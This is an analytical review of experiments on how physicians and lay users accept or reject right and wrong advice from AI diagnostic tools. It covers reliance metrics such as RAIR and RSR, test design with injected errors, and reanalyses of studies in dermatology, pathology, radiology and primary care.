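A good tool rarely makes errors, so a test that relies on its natural errors gives users few chances to reject wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a tool's natural errors. They recorded 736 decisions by 46 physicians, but only 48 involved wrong advice to a physician whose first answer was right. The physicians kept their answer in 65% of these, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take around 350 such decisions, or about 335 physicians at the same rate. If 30% of the advice were wrong, about 140 physicians would be enough.

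Adding errors distorts the measure of a tool's overall effect, though. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with help from a simple text classifier. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In the group that saw only its verdicts, accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. That result is a poor guide to the classifier's value in normal use, where about one verdict in seven would be wrong. A tester who adds errors should measure how users respond to right and to wrong advice separately, then calculate the overall effect at the tool's real error rate.

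Even that calculation depends on users behaving the same way when errors are rarer. People who see many errors may stop following the tool. A tester can check this by giving different groups different error rates. Participants' expectations also matter. Chanda and colleagues' invitations did not reveal that some of the answers would be wrong, since a warning would have put the physicians on guard.

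An error also has to be believable. If a tool diagnoses an ectopic pregnancy in a 54-year-old man with chest pain, every doctor will reject it, and the test will make them look more careful than they are. But users can't detect an error, however careful they are, if nothing in the case or their own knowledge contradicts it. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when users can't detect errors at all, the best they can do is follow whichever is right more often, the tool or their own judgment.

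The safest source of plausible errors is the tool itself. Testers can run it on many cases and select some of those it got wrong, as was done with the hotel reviews. If they have to write an error themselves, they should support it with reasons as fluent and detailed as those given for the right advice, because clumsy writing would reveal the error. They can then try the errors on a few clinicians and report how many caught each one. If a test has only obvious errors, it will produce a high rate of resistance, but a hospital will learn very little from it.

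### Trust ratings and observed decisions

A questionnaire is much cheaper than any of these experiments, and people who say they trust a tool tend to follow it more. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers about relying on an AI correlated moderately with how often they took its advice (r = 0.425) and accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. But a person who follows the tool more often may also follow more of its wrong advice.

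Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that influenced the classifier's output, participants who had initially been wrong switched to the classifier's correct answer in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% without highlighting. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a rushed doctor may follow a tool she distrusts, and a doctor who trusts the tool may still reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient.

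Doctors' ratings of whole models are a little more informative. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians scored and ranked case analyses by several LLMs and by other physicians. The physicians generally saw models with higher medical benchmark scores as more capable, although the gains in perceived capability shrank as benchmark scores rose. However, a doctor who can identify the better of two models may still be unable to tell which of that model's answers are wrong.

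In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure trust in a way that was closer to behaviour. For each of 315 cases with medical images, three physicians ranked three answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools such as literature search and image analysis, o3 without those tools, and GPT-4o. The researchers counted a first-place ranking as trust.

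Another LLM graded the answers and marked o3 with tools right in only 34.9% of cases. The physicians ranked 49 of its 205 wrong answers (23.9%) first, which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. But a strict ranking puts some answer first even when all three are wrong, so the physicians might not have acted on any of the 49. Similarly, a right answer counted as distrusted if it ranked second to another right answer. That may be why more than half of the right answers from o3 without tools were counted as "AI aversion".

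The rankings followed accuracy to some extent, since 105 of the 110 right answers from o3 with tools ranked first. The physicians were much less selective about its reasoning. They preferred it to the reasoning of o3 without tools in 265 cases, so its final answer was wrong in at least 155 of them. The physicians never diagnosed the cases themselves, so the study can't show whether either version of o3 would have improved or worsened their diagnoses.

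### Two rates that have to go together

Counting how often users follow the advice does not show whether they can tell right advice from wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a tool that is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a user who follows it seven times. The user gets all ten decisions right if those are the seven right recommendations, but only four if they include all three wrong ones.

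RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, measure these behaviours separately. RAIR is how often users adopt right advice after a wrong first answer, and RSR is how often they keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

A user who accepts everything has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who ignores the tool has the reverse, so either rate alone would give a perfect score to someone who exercises no judgement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only listed important features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation, so a tester who reported only RAIR would have recommended the examples.

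The two rates are easier to interpret together because they add up to 100% for anyone who switches to the tool's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong. For example, a user who gives in to the tool in 30% of disagreements regardless of its accuracy has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. In the hotel experiment, the group without highlighting had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, a total of 101.5%. This group switched to the tool's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), so the high RSR mostly reflects a general reluctance to switch, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

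A total well above 100% is a better sign, but it doesn't prove that users judged the advice. People often have some idea of when they are guessing, so a doctor who follows the tool whenever she feels unsure will switch more often on the cases she got wrong, even if she never reads the tool's reasons. To account for this, testers can ask users how confident they are before showing the advice, then compare decisions made with equal confidence.

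### 736 decisions about skin disease

Chanda and colleagues give enough detail to calculate all of this for a current kind of tool. Their tool, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook, then uses an LLM (Llama-4 Scout in this study) to answer from the results. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers had registered the plan in advance.

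Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper reports the totals and the two groups of disagreements, and subtraction gives the last two rows of this table.

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| **All** | | **736** | **608** | **128** |

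RAIR was 110 of 171 (64.3%) and RSR was 31 of 48 (64.6%). The two rates add up to 129%, so these physicians were much more selective than the people judging hotel reviews. The physicians gave no confidence ratings before seeing the advice, so part of this selectivity may come from knowing when they were unsure of their own answers.

The net gain is corrections minus losses. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, a gain of 87 decisions, or 11.8 percentage points. RSR accounts for only 17 of the 23 losses. In the other six, the physician and CORA had both been right, and the physician then changed to a wrong answer. The paper doesn't explain these reversals, which may have been second thoughts, misreadings of a cited passage or misclicks. Because RAIR and RSR exclude cases of initial agreement, a tester who used only those rates would have missed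 these six losses and calculated a gain of 93.

CORA was right in 644 (171 + 473) of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The paper doesn't state this figure, but two others are consistent with it. CORA scored 86.4% on the larger pool from which the researchers drew the questions. For 192 questions that three physicians rated, the reported percentages imply 168 right answers, also 87.5%.

Physicians who had accepted every answer would therefore have scored 87.5%, almost five points more than they did. Their RSR would have been zero, and they would have given up all 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. With perfect judgement in every disagreement, they would have scored 94%. Blind acceptance can thus raise overall accuracy when the tool is better than its users, which is a reason to report accuracy together with both rates.

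The study had no group without CORA, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the questions twice. In the 44 cases where a physician's first answer and CORA's advice were both wrong, the final answer was never right, which suggests that reconsidering a question seldom corrected an error by itself. But these may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong advice may have discouraged further thought. The physicians also had no access to guidelines or a search engine, so the study can't show how much CORA adds to the resources a clinic already has.

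### The same reliance with a less accurate tool

A less accurate tool gives users fewer chances to correct their mistakes and more chances to abandon right answers. The table applies the physicians' RAIR and RSR to 1,000 imaginary decisions, on the assumption that the tool is equally accurate whether users are right or wrong at first. It leaves out cases where users change their answer after the tool agrees with them.

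| Users right alone | Tool right | Mistakes corrected | Right answers lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 174 | 25 | +149 |
| 70% | 70% | 135 | 74 | +61 |
| 70% | 50% | 96 | 124 | −28 |
| 90% | 70% | 45 | 96 | −51 |

For users who are right 70% of the time, the tool does harm if its accuracy is below about 56%. For users who are right 90% of the time, that threshold rises to about 83%. These numbers are realistic, since in the lung clinic described earlier, the physicians scored about 91% and the best LLM 65%.

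*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an actual loss of this kind. Pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support, judging whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. Right advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements, and wrong advice led them to abandon 38 right ones. The paper reports a 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 of the 560 assessments. That rate looks low partly because the 560 include every assessment where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone.

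Users might follow a poor tool less often than they follow CORA, which would limit the harm. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people relied too much on highly accurate automated aids and too little on less accurate ones. But users can adjust only if they learn that the tool is poor. Chanda and colleagues never told the physicians which answers were right, and doctors in a clinic may not find out either.

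### When a source seemed to support the advice

The physicians' reliance on CORA varied greatly with what they thought of its sources.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the sources almost never gave up a right answer. Those who did see support gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%). Physicians adopted right advice under the same conditions not much more often (77%). So once a source seemed to support CORA's answer, the physicians hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

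Those two cells contain only 23 and 25 decisions, so a single different decision would move either percentage by about four points. The difference in RSR is still too large to attribute to chance, but a rough calculation puts it anywhere from about 35 to 80 points.

The bigger doubt is about cause, because the physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously. Physicians who knew little about the disease may have been more likely both to accept the passage and to change their answer. Chanda and colleagues tried to prevent this by reminding physicians above every rating to judge the source separately from the answer, but physicians may not have done so. The researchers call their estimates of harmful reliance imprecise and observational.

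The test also made the physicians look at sources more carefully than many users would. They had to rate every passage, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. On the other hand, the researchers withheld the names of the guidelines and the textbook, and seeing those names might have made a weak passage more persuasive.

Where physicians saw support, they corrected 93 wrong answers and gave up 15 right ones because of wrong advice, so the result doesn't show that the citations did more harm than good. Their judgement of the sources was also somewhat informative. In the disagreements the table covers, they saw support for 71% of CORA's right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. With a less accurate tool, the same behaviour could introduce more errors than it corrected.

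To find out whether a citation causes the change of mind, a tester would have to assign citations at random. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, only share its topic or contradict it, and showing some answers with no citation. A passage can't truly support a wrong answer, so the most useful comparison for wrong answers would be between citing a passage on the same topic and citing nothing.

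## What clinicians do with wrong and with correct advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments that give clinicians a mixture of right and wrong computer advice. Clinicians are usually less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice, but few of the experiments show how accurate they would have been without any. Clinicians also reject advice that would have corrected them. This gets less attention, but in some studies it leads to as many wrong diagnoses as following wrong advice does.

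### From desktop programs to mammograms

*Enhancement of Clinicians' Diagnostic Reasoning by Computer-Based Consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and colleagues, 1999) reports a study of 216 people, split equally among faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students. For each of nine difficult cases, participants listed possible diagnoses, consulted Iliad or QMR, and then wrote a second list. The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the first lists and 45.4% of the second.

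That six-point gain is the net result of changes in both directions. According to a later review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis after wrong advice in about 6% of cases, so they must have gained a correct one in about 12%. Nobody in the experiment reconsidered the cases without a program, so thinking again may explain some of the changes in both directions.

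*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) tested the interpretation that an ECG machine prints on the tracing, which hospital doctors already saw every day. Thirty internal medicine residents read tracings with and without the printed interpretation. They identified 55.4% of the findings correctly with it and 48.9% without it. Correct printouts raised their accuracy from 53.1% to 68.1%. Accuracy fell from 56.7% to 48.3% when the printout was wrong, but that drop could have been due to chance.

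The residents' agreement with the machine's errors changed much more, rising from 34.6% when they had not seen its interpretation to 67.7% when they had. So about half of the errors they shared with the machine after seeing its interpretation would have occurred anyway, because residents can also misread a tracing that a machine misreads. Counting every match with wrong advice as over-reliance therefore overstates how much residents over-rely on the machine.

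Losses were much larger in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that began with a series of correct suggestions. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and then assigned a category themselves. Sánchez gives the share they rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
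|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well, so anyone who tested them only with correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made no difference.

The radiologists never read these mammograms unaided, so the last column combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. In a smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included far more AI failures than a screening service would meet.

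*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which researchers varied the order of right and wrong diagnostic suggestions. The order did not affect whether physicians accepted the next suggestion, so an opening run of right suggestions may matter less than one would expect. Physicians were better at accepting right suggestions than at rejecting wrong ones.

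### Forty-four physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) is the closest LLM counterpart to these experiments. The study ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to check their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using their usual reference sources and an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendation.

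Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group the answers came from scored them on the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained errors in half of their cases averaged 73.3%. The first group also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases compared with 76.1%.

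Qazi and colleagues report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), although subtracting the two average scores gives 11.6 points. The subtraction uses whatever answers each group handed in, while an adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that typically allows for some cases being harder and some physicians stronger than others.

An invented example shows how adjustment can widen the gap. Suppose flawed advice lowers every score by 14 points, from 90 to 76 on easy cases and from 70 to 56 on hard ones. The group with error-free advice completes equal numbers of each and averages 80. The group with flawed advice runs short of time and skips some hard cases, so 62% of its answers are on easy ones and it averages 68.4. The raw gap is 11.6 points, although the flawed advice lowered every score by 14. A chance difference in skill between two groups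 of 22 physicians could also shrink the raw gap.

Neither figure measures the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group also received three correct ones. If its physicians did as well as the others on those three, their overall score of 73.3% implies an average of about 62% on the vignettes with errors. The same calculation for the top diagnosis also gives about 62%. Wrong recommendations therefore probably lowered scores on the affected vignettes by closer to 23 points than 12, but the physicians still put the right diagnosis first in most of them. Some had never opened the recommendation, and others must have rejected it.

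The comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also doesn't show that the 20-hour course was useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

### Sixty patients who contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians could learn from the results of following bad advice. The decisions concerned treatment, not diagnosis. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were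 meaningless, since patients in both groups responded identically.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points regardless of the label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
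|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average effectiveness rating (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average effectiveness rating (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled as having low sensitivity. At the recovery rates the researchers had set, that meant between six and seven fewer recoveries per physician.

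The physicians' own choices also limited what they could learn. Judging whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and in the first experiment the average physician left only about three of the highly sensitive patients untreated. But lack of data can't explain the second experiment, in which the average physician withheld the drug from about 19 patients in the low-sensitivity group, 70% of whom could be expected to recover without it, and still rated the drug 47 out of 100 for that group.

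Vinas and colleagues concede that some deference was reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and had no reason to think the AI was untested. In practice, they would also have had a patient's history and other treatments to consider. The effect doesn't seem to depend on AI, because the same team had found the same pattern in members of the public who weren't told that an AI had assigned the labels.

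In the first experiment, the physicians also rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it higher did not follow its labels significantly more closely, so a trust questionnaire would not have identified the physicians most influenced by the AI.

### Advice that some doctors could not see

In a live consultation, the advice changes as the patient talks, so researchers can't easily collect the doctor's answer first. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, drawn from 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to each conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations. The researchers got round the problem by showing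 the doctor these suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations and hiding them in the other 120.

The hidden suggestions show how often doctors and the assistant agree when the assistant cannot influence the doctor. This table compares the doctor's first diagnosis with the suggestions that the assistant rated as highly likely. The counts come from the paper. For the percentages in the first row, the assistant is assumed to be right in every consultation where the researchers did not classify it as wrong.

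| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: doctor's diagnosis matched | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor's diagnosis matched | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the doctors saw a wrong suggestion, they made the same mistake as the assistant in 57% of consultations. They also did so in 40% of consultations in the hidden group, where they saw no suggestion, so the advice cannot account for all of the 57%. The assistant's only input was the conversation between doctor and patient, so if the doctor failed to ask an important question, both the doctor and the assistant could reach the same wrong diagnosis.

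Seeing the suggestions raised doctors' agreement with the assistant by about 18 points when it was right and 17 points when it was wrong. They seem to have moved towards it equally in both cases, much as the people judging hotel reviews did. The 17-point increase is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37 points. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they added explanations to an AI's advice. Medical students' accuracy rose by 6.3 points when the advice was right and fell by 4.9 points when it was wrong.

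The counts also allow a rough estimate of the harm from wrong advice compared with no advice. The doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations with visible suggestions and 61 with hidden ones. Subtracting the matches with a right suggestion leaves 6 right diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the doctor saw a wrong suggestion (12%), and 14 in the 47 where the wrong suggestion was hidden (30%). This assumes that every match with a right suggestion was a right diagnosis, and the numbers are small. Still, this comparison, which the Pakistani trial lacks, suggests that seeing wrong advice made the doctors less accurate.

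The assistant helped overall because it was right more often than wrong. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation. These included the correct one in 75% of consultations when doctors could see the assistant's suggestions, and in 65% when they could not. After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 22.6. The improvement in the first diagnosis alone was smaller and could have been due to chance.

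The doctors without suggestions couldn't consult a search engine or a guideline, so the gain may be smaller in normal consultations than in the study. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. Consultations with visible suggestions took 11% longer, an average of 35 extra seconds.

### Right advice that clinicians turned down

Under-reliance is easy to overlook because the tool's output contains no mistake. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) was designed to study over-reliance, but it reports figures for both errors. Eight pathologists classified 115 biopsy slides from the larynx as normal, mildly precancerous, severely precancerous or cancerous. They classified each slide once unaided and once with an image-reading model, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The model displayed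 its prediction, a confidence score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

The pathologists found 88.8% of the cancers with the model, compared with 82.7% without it. Each round included 312 cancer readings, so they missed about 35 with the model and 54 without it. The model had also missed the cancer in 19 of those 35. In five readings, the pathologist found the cancer unaided and then missed it with the model, which is the study's clearest evidence of over-reliance.

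In another 15 of the misses, the model had correctly predicted cancer, 12 times with high confidence, but the pathologist chose the severely precancerous category. Pathologists missed about three times as many cancers by rejecting correct advice as by giving up a correct answer for wrong advice. Some of these rejections may have been defensible, because the border between the two categories is a matter of judgement and the reference standard was the opinion of two experts. But a hospital that warned its pathologists only about over-reliance could cause more of these errors.

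The model classified three slides of severe precancer as cancer, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

### GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with a doctor

The trial in which GPT-4 outscored the doctors using it has become the standard example of under-reliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. These came from a set of 105 never-published cases that Berner and colleagues had used thirty years earlier to compare the desktop programs. Half the physicians could use ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources.

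For each case, the physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored every part. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit, but a smaller but still useful one remains possible. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8.

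The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 themselves, three times. Its median score was 92%, and it outscored physicians working without it by an estimated 16 points (interval 2 to 30). That estimate is based on only 18 answers from a single model.

Physicians with access to the model could seemingly have matched its score of 92% by copying its answers. Goh and colleagues did not test why the physicians scored lower, and several explanations remain possible.

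Distrust is the simplest explanation. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had consulted GPT-4, but the physicians may have dismissed its advice. Other clinicians do dismiss correct advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when dermatology physicians were wrong and CORA was right, the physicians kept their answer 36% of the time.

Poor prompting could also explain the gap, and Goh and colleagues discuss this explanation most fully. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians received no training, and 9 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used an LLM once or never. Physicians who used LLMs more than once a month gained more from access (5 points) than the rest (−0.5 points), but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. If poor prompting does explain the gap, the physicians never saw the answers that scored 92%, so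 their problem was getting good advice rather than recognising it.

A physician who has read the case and settled on a diagnosis may also look for confirmation and discount anything else. Lopez and colleagues showed that an LLM tends to repeat a guess that the physician types in, so the model can reinforce this anchoring. But anchoring doesn't completely prevent doctors from benefiting from advice, because in the trial summarised by *AI Consilium* an AI helped doctors even when it gave its opinion after theirs.

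The scoring grid may also have favoured GPT-4. An LLM will fill every box with relevant findings in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may write only what seems important. Some of GPT-4's 16-point lead could therefore reflect fuller written answers rather than better diagnoses. Comparing only the final diagnoses would reduce this problem, but the published comparison between GPT-4 and the physicians uses the full score.

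A trial could separate these explanations by giving some physicians the model's best answer directly. If they scored close to 92%, prompting would be the likely cause, and if they still scored 76%, the likely cause would be distrust or anchoring. The Pakistani trial came close to this design. Its physicians received prepared recommendations, and those whose recommendations contained no errors averaged 84.9%. That fits the prompting explanation, but these physicians also had 20 hours of training, and the two trials used different models and took place in different countries.

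### Later trials with gains

There have been other randomised trials on open-ended diagnostic reasoning besides Goh and colleagues', which Sánchez describes as the only one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial of 60 physicians with AI training. Those with GPT-4o and conventional resources scored about 71%, and those with conventional resources alone scored about 43%.

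The 28-point gain may not contradict the earlier result, because the physicians without an LLM scored only 43%, compared with 74% in the American trial, and so had far more room to improve. Training is the obvious explanation for the different results, but the trial doesn't isolate its effect because both groups received it. Qazi and colleagues' trial had no group without ChatGPT. If such a group had scored near 43% on that trial's vignettes, even the physicians who received errors in half of their advice would have done better with ChatGPT than without it. However, the cases and scoring may differ too much for this comparison to count as evidence.

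In a Stanford trial reported in Medical Economics' *AI chatbots enhance physician decision-making, but don’t replace it* (2025), physicians with a chatbot also made better treatment decisions than those with internet searches and medical references, a gain of about 6.5 percentage points. They did as well as the chatbot alone, unlike the physicians in the diagnostic trial a year earlier.

Goh, Bunning and colleagues asked 50 physicians questions about a patient with chest pain, then let them revise their answers with help from GPT-4 (*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 2025). Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The physicians were willing to change their minds, but because they all had GPT-4 for the second attempt, the researchers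 can't separate its help from the benefit of a second look.

The size of the gain seems to depend heavily on what the comparison group was allowed to use and how well it scored. The doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' trial had no references, and the physicians who scored 43% had plenty of room to improve. The American physicians in 2023 had their normal resources and scored 74%. All of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so none shows how doctors work with the models of 2026. A more accurate model would give wrong advice less often, but doctors would still have to accept its correct advice to benefit.

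### Does experience protect?

In the mammogram study, experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions: very experienced radiologists lost 37 points and inexperienced ones lost 60. In the larynx study, specialists in head and neck disease made less dangerous mistakes than their colleagues on the cancers that the model missed. One specialist accepted a prediction of severe precancer, which would still have led to treatment. Another rejected a prediction of mild precancer and chose severe. Two less experienced pathologists accepted predictions of mild precancer or normal tissue. The model had marked all of these predictions as low in confidence, but the less experienced pathologists did not act on the warning. With eight pathologists and six such slides, the study is too small to show how often such mistakes occur.

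Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, ADIS, in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*. ADIS underlines sentences in a child's records that match the official criteria for autism, counts the criteria met and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each judged four real cases, two of them with ADIS.

| | ADIS right | ADIS wrong | No ADIS |
|---|---|---|---|
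| Trainees | 11 of 16 correct (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Fully trained clinicians | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |

Leroy and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance among trainees and scepticism among trained clinicians that may sometimes go too far. The statistical test supports a difference between the groups, but only ten decisions, on two children, involved wrong advice. Six of the ten concerned a child whose records still contained a sentence saying the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove. ADIS suggested no autism, and four of the six participants agreed with it despite that sentence. Without ADIS, three of six participants also got the case wrong.

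The participants decided whether to refer the child for an evaluation, but their decisions were judged against an expert's diagnosis. A cautious doctor may reasonably refer a child who turns out not to have autism. This could make trained clinicians look less accurate than they are, for reasons unrelated to ADIS. Confidence did not predict accuracy in either group. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 when ADIS was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

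Press accounts of the trial by Qazi and colleagues describe the reverse pattern, in which experienced doctors did worse after flawed advice. But only 22 physicians received that advice. Splitting them by experience leaves perhaps a dozen in each group, so two or three doctors could determine which group looks worse. A much larger trial would be needed to overturn the mammogram result.

Experienced clinicians may also benefit less from correct advice, since they make fewer mistakes. In the 1999 experiment, students gained more from Iliad and QMR than residents and faculty did. In the live-assistant study, the doctors who had done worst unaided gained an estimated 35 points, while the best group showed no clear gain. The assistant also seemed to help most on the hardest cases and to do slight harm on the easiest.

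Part of that last pattern is probably an artefact. Cusacovich and colleagues measured each doctor's ability from about nine unaided consultations, then used the same consultations as the baseline for judging the assistant's effect. A doctor who had bad luck in those nine would count as weak and appear to improve with the assistant even if it had no effect. The measure of case difficulty has the same flaw and rests on about three unaided consultations per case. Researchers can avoid the problem by first testing doctors on a separate set of cases.

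Years in practice are a crude measure of the knowledge a doctor needs to catch an error. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, physicians with an average of 13 years' experience followed meaningless labels much as members of the public had done. The disease was invented, so their experience gave them no knowledge of it. A cardiologist with 30 years' experience may be in a similar position when a tool suggests a rare skin condition. Testers should therefore record how well each participant knows the disease in question as well as how long they have practised.

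## How patients and the public judge the advice

Patients usually know less about the disease than the clinicians in these experiments did, and they also have to describe their own symptoms to the tool. If they leave out an important symptom, the advice may already be poor by the time they judge it. A test with lay users therefore has to examine the whole conversation to find where errors arise.

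### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined that they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema with friends. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

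Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. A participant's answer counted as right if it named at least one condition on any of the four lists.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group contributed 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, 600 times each.

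| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

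The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that somewhat less than half of its answers named one. The four groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek care. They were right in 43% of cases overall, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and all four tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors did.

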